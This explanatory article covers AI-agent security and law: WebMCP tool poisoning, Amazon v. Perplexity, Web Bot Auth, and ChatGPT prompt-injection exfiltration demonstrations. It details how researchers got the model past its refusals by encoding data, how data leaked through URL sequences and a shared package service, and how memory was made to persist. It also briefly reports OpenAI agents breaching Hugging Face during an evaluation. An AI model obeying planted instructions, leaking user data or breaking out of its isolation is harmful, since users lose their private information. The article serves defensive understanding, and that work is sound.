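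The experiment also differed from ordinary use. Lee and colleagues used a polyfill, which is JavaScript that imitates a missing browser feature, instead of Chrome's own version of WebMCP. A polyfill runs among the page's other scripts, so it may be easier to tamper with. Their agent ran as a separate program without a visible browser or the full set of browser protections, and there was nobody watching who might have stopped it. Success rates in Chrome could be quite different. But the underlying weakness would exist without the polyfill, because a script that the clinic loads into its page still counts as part of the clinic's site.

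### Tools that ask for too much personal data

A site's owner can misuse tools without any outside script. Huang, who works at Microsoft, gives the example of a shop with a tool for finding dresses. The tool could reasonably have inputs for size and price, but the shop could also add inputs for the customer's age, location and pregnancy status. A person who saw those fields on a form might leave them blank or close the page. An agent that has this information may fill it in because the tool lists those inputs.

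The shop could then build a profile of someone who never logged in or agreed to share this information. The drafting group's *security privacy questionnaire* calls such requests a "novel challenge" for people who build agents. WebMCP itself doesn't reveal personal information, but it lets each site decide what information its tools request.

A browser can't easily block these requests based on the inputs' names. A dentist has good reason to ask whether a patient is pregnant, because pregnancy may affect treatment, and a dress shop might ask to show maternity clothes. The agent has to judge whether the user's request requires the information. Chrome for Developers advises agent builders to allow personal data in a tool call only when the tool strictly needs it, and suggests having a second model check the call. If the user asked for a blue dress under €100, the agent could leave out her age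 or ask her before sharing it. If the tool requires her age, the agent can still search the shop's ordinary page.

In a related test of the input schema, Lee and colleagues recorded whether an agent called the malicious tool, but did not separately report how much unnecessary personal information the agent included. Their test doesn't measure this problem, because an agent might refuse to call a suspicious tool and still answer every question from a shop it trusts.

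### Chrome's advice on safer tools

In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) published security guidance for developers of WebMCP tools, which it updated in September. In August it published *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026), which covers checks in the site's own code. The browser or the site can enforce some of the recommended measures, but others depend on honest labeling.

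| Measure | Purpose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `untrustedContentHint` | Warns that a tool may return text from outsiders | An honest label and an agent that acts on it |
| `consequentialHint` | Marks actions that may need the user's approval | An honest label and an agent or browser that asks |
| `readOnlyHint` | Marks a tool that changes nothing | An honest label |
| `exposedTo` and Permissions Policy | Limit which other origins can see or offer tools | The browser enforces them |
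| Length limits | Keep descriptions and results short | Voluntary, unless the agent's software rejects longer text |
| Server-side checks | Reject actions that break the site's rules | The site's server enforces them |

**Hints for untrusted content.** The clinic's tool for returning patients' reviews should set `untrustedContentHint` to mark them as untrusted. Nobody verifies the hint, but it can still help because a malicious reviewer can't remove it. It depends on the agent treating the marked text with suspicion, which the hint can't guarantee. If the attacker controls the tool, the hint is useless because the attacker can leave it out.

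**Hints for consequential actions.** The clinic could use `consequentialHint` to mark cancellations that incur a fee. The agent or browser can then ask the patient to confirm, but the hint doesn't force it to. In W3C's minutes of 14 May 2026, Hofmann notes that drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but that a calendar invitation to other people is harder to classify. The hint can also clear up unintended ambiguity, as in Huang's example of a tool named `finalizeCart`, which could either display the cart or complete the purchase.

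**Read-only labels.** Chrome for Developers tells agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly says otherwise. This is a sensible way to handle a missing label, but a false label may still let a malicious tool run without the user's approval. One of Chrome's demonstration extensions always trusts the labels, according to Chrome for Developers. Agent-browser, software that lets agents control a browser, is safer because a page's labels can't bypass the software's own permissions and confirmation rules, according to its documentation. An agent could let labels add a confirmation but never remove one, though it would then interrupt the user more often.

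The draft has a function for asking the user a question during a tool call, but the page is responsible for displaying the question, so a malicious tool can skip it. W3C's minutes of 11 June 2026 record that the drafters discussed replacing the function and agreed to begin with a mode called "interactive".

By default, other websites and embedded frames from other origins can't see a page's tools. A developer can list trusted exceptions in `exposedTo`. Chrome for Developers advises caution even with read-only tools, since they can reveal personal information such as a list of a user's favourite products. Under a separate browser rule, the Permissions Policy, a frame from another origin can't register tools unless the site allows it.

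These limits would stop an advertisement in a separate frame from adding a tool, but not Lee and colleagues' attacker, whose script runs in the page itself and therefore has the clinic's origin. The drafters' agenda for 16 April included protecting tools from such scripts, but their resolution dealt with access by other origins. A clinic that has to carry advertising is safer putting it in a frame from another origin than loading it as a script.

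Lee and colleagues also tested two defences of their own. One tied each tool's name to the source that first registered it, and the other restricted what data an agent could send to third-party tools. Each reduced leaks to zero for the attacks it targeted, without noticeably affecting task completion. Agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, so the protection didn't depend on the model recognising it. But the researchers simulated the origin check in the software that connected the agent to the page. To make the same check, a browser would need a way to tell the clinic's own scripts from an advertiser's when both run in the same page.

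**Length limits.** Chrome for Developers recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description, 150 for a parameter's description, 30 for a name and 1,500 for a result. It also tells agent builders to reject results that exceed a set number of tokens. If an agent's software enforced the limit on tool descriptions, it would block the 1,203-word description. But that attack was the least successful of the five, and its malicious instruction was within roughly the first 40 words, which would easily fit into 500 characters.

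**Server-side checks** are the clinic's strongest protection against unwanted actions, since Chrome for Developers warns that the limits in an input schema are not guaranteed. The newer guide recommends checking that the user is authorised, the request refers to exactly the right record and the steps come in a safe order. It also recommends tying the user's approval to one exact plan for a short time. If a patient approves an appointment on Thursday at 15:30 and the agent changes it to 14:30, the approval no longer applies. The clinic can also use a unique key for each booking to reject accidental duplicates.

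The clinic should run these checks on its server, because a malicious script can interfere with code in the page. Even then, the server can protect only the clinic's own records. If the agent gives a patient's details to a malicious tool, the tool can send them to the attacker without contacting the clinic's server.

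## Amazon v. Perplexity and who may let an agent into an account

A clinic that adds tools for agents to its booking page has chosen to let them in, but Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to keep its agent out of the Amazon store. Perplexity's users kept shopping with the agent, and Amazon sued. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the users were the ones accessing Amazon. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the main US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

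### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. The court's opinion, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), describes how the Assistant works. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks it to buy dish soap:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, like any other browser.
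2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which product to open.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, Comet requests the next page from Amazon, and the process repeats.

Perplexity's servers choose the agent's steps and receive screenshots of the customer's account pages, but only the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit's decision depended on this arrangement.

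Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it objected again after the launch. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant for a while, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then deliberately changed how the Assistant identified itself. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf.

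### Whether the user's permission is enough

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1980s law that makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act also lets a company sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon added a claim under a similar California law.

Amazon's customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had refused to allow it. The district court therefore had to decide whether the customers' permission was enough.

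The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it had messages sent to users' friends through Facebook, with the users' consent. Power carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that Power could reasonably have relied on its users' consent at first, but not after the letter. It compared Power to a person whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If the bank has banned him from the building, the key does not entitle him to come in.

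Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco followed that precedent on 9 March 2026, when she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" and that customers' private account information went to Perplexity's servers. Amazon had also spent far more than $5,000, partly on employees' time developing tools to block Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that an agent's access could break the law even when the account's owner had agreed to it.

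The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify that it had done so. Chesney gave the company seven days to go to the appeals court, which paused the order before it took effect.

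Chesney said at the hearing that the case was close. Her short written order treated the Assistant's activity as access by Perplexity without explaining why. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

### Why the appeals court held that users access Amazon

*9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one of the three appeals judges worried at the 11 June hearing about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. The judges vacated it on 4 August. They considered who had accessed Amazon's computers and concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had. They did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into an account.

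The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon. The remaining question was whether Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon through the tool. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the Ninth Circuit held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entering.

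Amazon argued that *Power Ventures* should decide the case. The judges replied that their court had simply assumed in 2016 that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a district court had excused a browser extension that logged the data Facebook sent to users. The judges didn't think that case matched exactly either, because the Assistant does more than collect data.

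The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law against liability. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's customers might have committed a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California may define access more broadly, but its law also concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

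The result depends heavily on the route the data takes. If Perplexity ran the same agent in a browser on its own computers, those computers would contact Amazon, and a court might well find that Perplexity had accessed the store. The customer would still get the same product, and Perplexity would see the same account pages. The distinction makes sense in a law about breaking into computers, but it is a poor guide to which agents are safe or protect customers' privacy.

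The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They expressly left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself counts as accessing the site. *Power Ventures* also remains law, so the user's permission may still not be enough when a company's own servers access a site after its owner has told the company to stop.

### Amazon's reasons for keeping agents out

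Amazon's best argument is that an outside company should not operate secretly inside its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson in connection with a later dispute. She compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and says such services should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part.

Customer data is another concern. An Amazon account can contain delivery addresses, payment information and past orders, and screenshots of its pages go to Perplexity, which has no agreement with Amazon. The customer chose Perplexity, but may not realise how much a screenshot of an account page shows.

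Amazon had less success with its evidence about security. It said several researchers had confirmed the risks of Comet. Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce those risks and that Perplexity had dealt with any such risks. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The judges called the security argument weak. They were also unconvinced by Amazon's worry that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, because customers who use it have chosen to take that chance.

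The general risk is real, although Amazon's evidence for it was weak. A prompt injection in a product review could lead an agent to place an order the customer never wanted. If Amazon knew that an agent was shopping, it could ask the customer to confirm unusual orders. This is a good argument for requiring agents to identify themselves, but a weaker one for banning them.

### Users' choice of tools

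Perplexity compares the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. It argues that the Assistant has no intentions beyond the user's instructions. The comparison is imperfect because Safari doesn't choose what to buy. But shoppers have always been able to ask someone else to choose for them, and Perplexity says they should be able to ask software too.

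Perplexity's appeal brief also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition so that it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon launched its own agentic products in 2025, and it has complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages. Amazon presents this as a loss for customers, but Amazon also loses, because it earns money by influencing what people buy.

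The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity for broader reasons. The judges said EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, described the technology "most clearly". After the decision, EFF wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools, and that many developers ask its lawyers about the risk. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the decision also benefits journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

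These are strong objections to treating an unwelcome browser as a break-in. They don't justify hiding the agent from the store, since a customer could choose Comet and Comet could still identify itself. But Amazon could then block Comet, and customers would lose the choice that Perplexity and EFF want to protect.

### What Amazon can still do

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

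The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The judges had limited their decision to the evidence before them, so new facts about what those servers do could reopen the question of access.

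The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites hiQ v. LinkedIn as an encouraging precedent for Amazon. hiQ, a data company, won an appeal against LinkedIn over the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

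However, Amazon's terms most clearly bind its customers, and suing or suspending them for using a browser would be unpopular. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face legal trouble if they had to check every site's terms before visiting. He also sees why a court might enforce a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels as other claims. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone else's property, in this case Amazon's servers. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG helped them avoid blocks. Courts may therefore look closely at how much an agent's maker does after the customer gives an instruction.

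Amazon continues to block agents, and the appeals court did not order it to admit them. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

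Ropes & Gray warns that an agent that contacts a site directly from its maker's servers may be treated differently under the CFAA from one that works in the user's browser. An assistant that checks a clinic's website overnight for cancelled appointments, while the patient's computer is off, would have to run on its maker's servers. The maker is safer if the clinic offers access through OAuth, because the clinic and the patient have then both given permission. OAuth would not settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because Amazon doesn't want to give permission.

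Congress could also change the rules. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The bill's full name includes the words "Nondiscriminatory Transfer".

### How a site recognises an agent

Browsers send a user-agent string with every request, a line of text that normally names the browser and operating system. An agent's maker can add the agent's name, such as `BookingAssistant/1.0`, so that a site can allow the agent, limit what it does or block it. The Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant this way as the core of the dispute.

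Software can put any text in its user-agent string, so the string doesn't prove what the software is. Chrome's string still includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", names from other browser families, so that older sites treat it as compatible. An agent can send the same string as an ordinary browser, and a malicious program can send the name of an agent that the site trusts.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes the second kind of deception much harder. It uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's maker signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. If the clinic receives a request from a booking assistant that uses Web Bot Auth, the process works like this:

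1. The assistant's maker has already published its public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The assistant's software prepares a request to the clinic. It lists the parts that the signature will cover, including the clinic's domain and an expiry time, and signs them with the private key.
3. It sends the request with the signature, the list of signed parts and a header that gives the maker's domain.
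4. The clinic's server gets the public key from that domain, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the time.
5. If both are valid, the clinic applies its own rules for that maker's agents. It might let them view free times but ask the patient to confirm a booking.

The list of signed parts looks roughly like this:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
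  keyid="key-fingerprint";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

`@authority` is the clinic's domain, and `signature-agent` is the header with the maker's domain. The two long numbers are times in seconds, one minute apart, so an attacker who copies the signed request can't use it for long. The attacker also can't send it to another site, because changing the domain would invalidate the signature. To block copies within that minute, a site can require a number that works only once.

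A valid signature proves that someone with the maker's private key signed those parts of the request. It doesn't protect the rest, which here includes the appointment time in the form, so the clinic still needs an encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing the time on the way. If someone steals the private key, their requests will pass the check until the maker replaces the key.

The scheme also can't identify agents that leave out the signature, because requests from ordinary browsers don't have one either. Sites then have to look for other signs, such as unusually regular clicks, and may block some real customers by mistake. Amazon evidently can recognise Muse without relying on a signature.

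This scheme is harder to apply to browsers such as Comet than to agents that run on a company's servers. If Perplexity put its private key in every copy of Comet, someone could extract the key and use it to sign requests from other software. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but its servers would then be more involved in every visit to Amazon. Its lawyers might advise against that after a decision that depended on how little Perplexity's servers interacted with Amazon's.

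Even a perfect signature identifies only the agent's maker, not the person using the agent. The clinic still needs a login or an access token to know which patient the agent is acting for, and neither shows that the patient asked for a specific action. If a planted instruction causes the agent to cancel her appointment, the request will carry a valid signature, just as it would if she had asked for the cancellation herself.

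## How planted instructions took data from connected email accounts

Users can give ChatGPT access to their Gmail accounts through a feature OpenAI added, but someone else may then direct the assistant. In three demonstrations published between September 2025 and September 2026, security researchers planted instructions that made ChatGPT read a connected mailbox and send them some of its contents. The security company Radware developed two of the attacks, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Check Point Research, part of another security company, found a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI has since closed the routes that all three used.

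In every demonstration, the stolen data left ChatGPT through features other than email, so a user who had let the assistant read mail but not send it would have been just as exposed.

### ShadowLeak and the email about restructuring

In Deep Research mode, ChatGPT spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it search the web and read their Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring. The email contained instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to a website. An attacker can hide such instructions from a person with tiny letters or white text on a white background, but the model still reads them.

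The planted email had no effect until the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee. ChatGPT then read the planted email along with a genuine one from the personnel department, and opened the attacker's web address with the employee's details added to it. Requesting a web page sends its address to the server. If an agent opens `example.com/maria-lopez`, whoever runs example.com can read the name, even if the page is empty.

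Radware calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The victim does have to ask ChatGPT to work with the mailbox, but people connect their mailboxes for that purpose.

In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's own browser loaded an image from the attacker's server, which an employer's network filters might catch. Deep Research opened the page from OpenAI's computers, so neither the user's screen nor the employer's network showed any sign of the leak.

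At first, the model refused a plain request to send the data. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious, searching for it online instead of opening it. Disguising the request as legitimate failed too. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning at the time, which helped the researchers see what was stopping them. They made progress by naming the browsing tool for the agent to use, and then by telling it to try again when a request failed. The agent still wouldn't put raw personal details in a web address, but it agreed to encode them first, supposedly for security. The software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

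Radware reports that the final version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The model's caution made the attack harder to develop, but once the researchers had found the right wording, they could apparently repeat it reliably.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

### ZombieAgent and the limit on web addresses

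After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses and let it open them only exactly as received. On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way around this limit. The attacks in Radware's *ZombieAgent* are based on this workaround.

The instructions again arrived in an email, which ChatGPT read when the user asked for help with Gmail. This time the attacker supplied ready-made web addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT opened them unaltered, in an order that spelled out the data. OpenAI's rule prevented the model from writing data into an address, but it could still send data by choosing which addresses to open.

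As with ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers, and the data had already been sent out before the user saw any answer. ChatGPT could reach the user's chat history and stored memories, as well as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub if the user had connected them. A planted instruction could also come from any of these services, or from a file the user gave to ChatGPT.

Radware used such a file to make the attack continue in new chats. Instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules in its Memory feature, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The user had to share the file only once.

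OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat after it had used a connected account, and from opening an attacker's addresses from Memory. But ChatGPT could still read Memory first and the connected account afterwards, which was enough for Radware's attack.

The researchers also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which could then send the same planted email to each address. In an office where many people have connected their mailboxes, one compromised account could expose many others.

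OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report, but Radware does not explain how. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

### A hidden channel between two ChatGPT accounts

Check Point's demonstration used ChatGPT's containers instead of the web. A container is an isolated environment where ChatGPT can run code for tasks such as analysing a file. OpenAI blocked these containers from contacting the internet directly or communicating with containers from other accounts. The containers still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal storage service called Artifactory.

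All the containers used the same service, and they could write to it as well as download from it. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that a container could attach text to a stored package, where a container from another account could read it. Check Point compared this to a shared clipboard. If the data was too long for one entry, the sender could split it up and the receiver could reassemble it.

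The attacker could deliver the initial instruction in three ways, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a conversation the attacker had shared, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured for a particular purpose. The instruction told ChatGPT to check the shared clipboard for further commands.

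In the test, the victim had connected Gmail and then sent ChatGPT an ordinary message about something else. ChatGPT answered it normally, but in the same turn it also picked up the attacker's command, read the mailbox and left the results on the clipboard for the attacker's account to collect.

The victim's only clue was a label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mailbox. An attentive user could then have disconnected the account to prevent further theft, but couldn't have stopped the first theft.

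OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory installation, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point published its report. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports the researchers' warning that other AI platforms may have the same design flaw.

### Why new ways out kept appearing

In these three cases, the data left through a web address that contained it, a sequence of fixed addresses and a package service. Researchers found other routes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes a hidden path from ChatGPT's code containers to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files.

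In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests so that a misled ChatGPT has fewer ways to leak data. Check Point also got around this setting, using a flaw in how ChatGPT handled pop-up windows. A specially written web page, previewed inside a chat, could open a pop-up outside the restrictions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

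OpenAI's fixes were still useful, because each one stopped a working attack even if the model would have followed the planted text. But OpenAI keeps adding features to ChatGPT, and data can leak through a feature that was never meant to send anything, such as the package service, which was there to download software.

These cases are weaker evidence about whether the model itself became harder to mislead. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent show that it still followed instructions in a stranger's email after the first fix. Check Point's instructions came from pasted prompts, shared chats and custom GPTs, and ChatGPT is supposed to follow some of those, since a custom GPT works only if the model follows its configuration. To measure progress, someone would have to send Radware's emails to newer models with the old routes for sending data out reopened.

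OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into stealing its user's data. If any one is missing, the theft fails because the agent has nothing to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions or can't send the data out.

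| Demonstration | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Connected Gmail | An email from a stranger | A web address with the data in it |
| ZombieAgent | Connected accounts, chats and memories | An email or a shared file | A sequence of ready-made addresses |
| Check Point's channel | Connected Gmail | A pasted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Text attached to stored packages |

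All three demonstrations fit the trifecta, which also helps explain why OpenAI's fixes concentrated on blocking the ways data could leave. An inbox supplies the other two elements, because it holds private messages and anyone who knows the address can write to it. Removing either would make the assistant useless for handling mail, so the outbound route is the easiest element to remove.

The trifecta is harder to apply as a rule for users. Someone who had read Willison could have protected themselves against ShadowLeak by not giving Deep Research access to Gmail and the web at the same time. The same person might have turned off web access and felt safe, but they would still have been exposed to Check Point's channel. They couldn't have known that the package service could send data out, and apparently OpenAI didn't know either.

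The trifecta also covers only data theft. Radware showed that planted instructions could alter the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, so that the user later received harmful medical advice. That attack needs untrusted content and permission to change something, but it doesn't need a way to send data out. An assistant that can delete mail or cancel appointments carries a similar risk even if it can't send data anywhere.

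### Agents that companies run

The same weakness exists in agents that companies set up for their own work. In 2026, the security company Capsule Security reported flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two products for building such agents. In both cases, an attacker could put instructions in a public web form, and the agent that processed the form would look up customer records and email them to the attacker. A company needs to read what strangers write in its forms, just as a user needs to read incoming mail. But the customers whose data was at risk had not connected anything to an AI assistant and had no setting they could change to protect themselves.

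Older and newer cases worked in a similar way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) catalogues 21 attacks and studies, six of them in enterprise AI tools. In August 2024, researchers used a message in a public channel to extract data through Slack's AI assistant. In January 2026, an uploaded document caused Notion's assistant to leak personnel data.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

The Radware and Check Point cases were all tests. For ShadowLeak, the researchers sent the planted email to themselves. According to Insurance Journal, they told reporters they had no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

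That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have been unlikely to notice an attack. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, said a company with a compromised account "wouldn't even know information was leaving". OpenAI could more easily look for past attacks, since the requests came from its own servers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research and said the company was continually improving its protections.

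One public record, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that data thefts had already occurred before OpenAI's fix. This is probably a mistake, because an AI system wrote the entry's summary and Radware's own report describes only demonstrations. It should not count as a confirmed case without a named victim or a first-hand account.

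*The Promptware Kill Chain* lists incidents and laboratory studies together, so its 21 entries can't be used as a count of thefts.

medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that, according to Check Point, the shared package service was also at the root of the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated that break-in in August 2026 and found that OpenAI agents had carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in shows that the isolation failed outside Check Point's tests, but it was not a theft of a user's email.

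### How common planted instructions are

Google checked whether attackers use prompt injection by searching for typical phrases in several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Each snapshot has 2 to 3 billion pages. Google had its Gemini model classify the results and then checked them by hand. In April 2026, it reported that malicious cases had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

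Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Many of the planted instructions it found were harmless, such as a hidden request to change the assistant's tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

Only a few of the planted instructions Google found were attempts to steal data, and these were crude. Google's example came from a site owner evidently experimenting. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. It still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs. In the same week, the security company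 Forcepoint also reported planted instructions on real websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) measured how common planted instructions are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

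The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions, often in parts of the server's response that visitors never see. In the wider collection, which included other sources, the most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. This would mainly annoy whoever was collecting the page. Users' comments and other posts contained 220 instructions on 127 pages, roughly one page in 9 million. These are the closest match to an attacker who plants text in a review of the clinic.

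The instructions seldom worked, either. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed them at most 8% of the time. The 8% was for smaller models reading plain text, and the rate fell to about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure. Radware's 100% success rate came from an email that researchers had refined over many attempts against one product. Typical planted instructions on the web are far weaker, but a determined attacker could refine one in the same way.

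Both studies probably undercount planted instructions, because they started by searching for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Such a search could easily miss text like Radware's planted email, which read like office correspondence. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

More importantly, a web archive doesn't include people's inboxes. Someone who plants text on a public page has to wait for an agent to visit, and that agent may have no access to anything valuable, whereas an email goes straight to a chosen person, whose assistant may already have access to years of correspondence. The rate of one page in 124,000 therefore doesn't show how many planted emails are in circulation. Mail providers and the companies that run the assistants have the data to find out.

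## The Vercel breach and the risks of standing access to work accounts

On 19 April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach in which an attacker stole a credential belonging to an AI tool. An employee had given the tool wide access to a company Google account, and the credential granted that access. The attacker didn't need to get a model to follow a stranger's instructions, as in the attacks on connected mailboxes.

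### From one employee's approval to customers' passwords

The tool was the AI Office Suite, which the small company Context.ai released in June 2025. Its agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, for which the suite used OAuth tokens.

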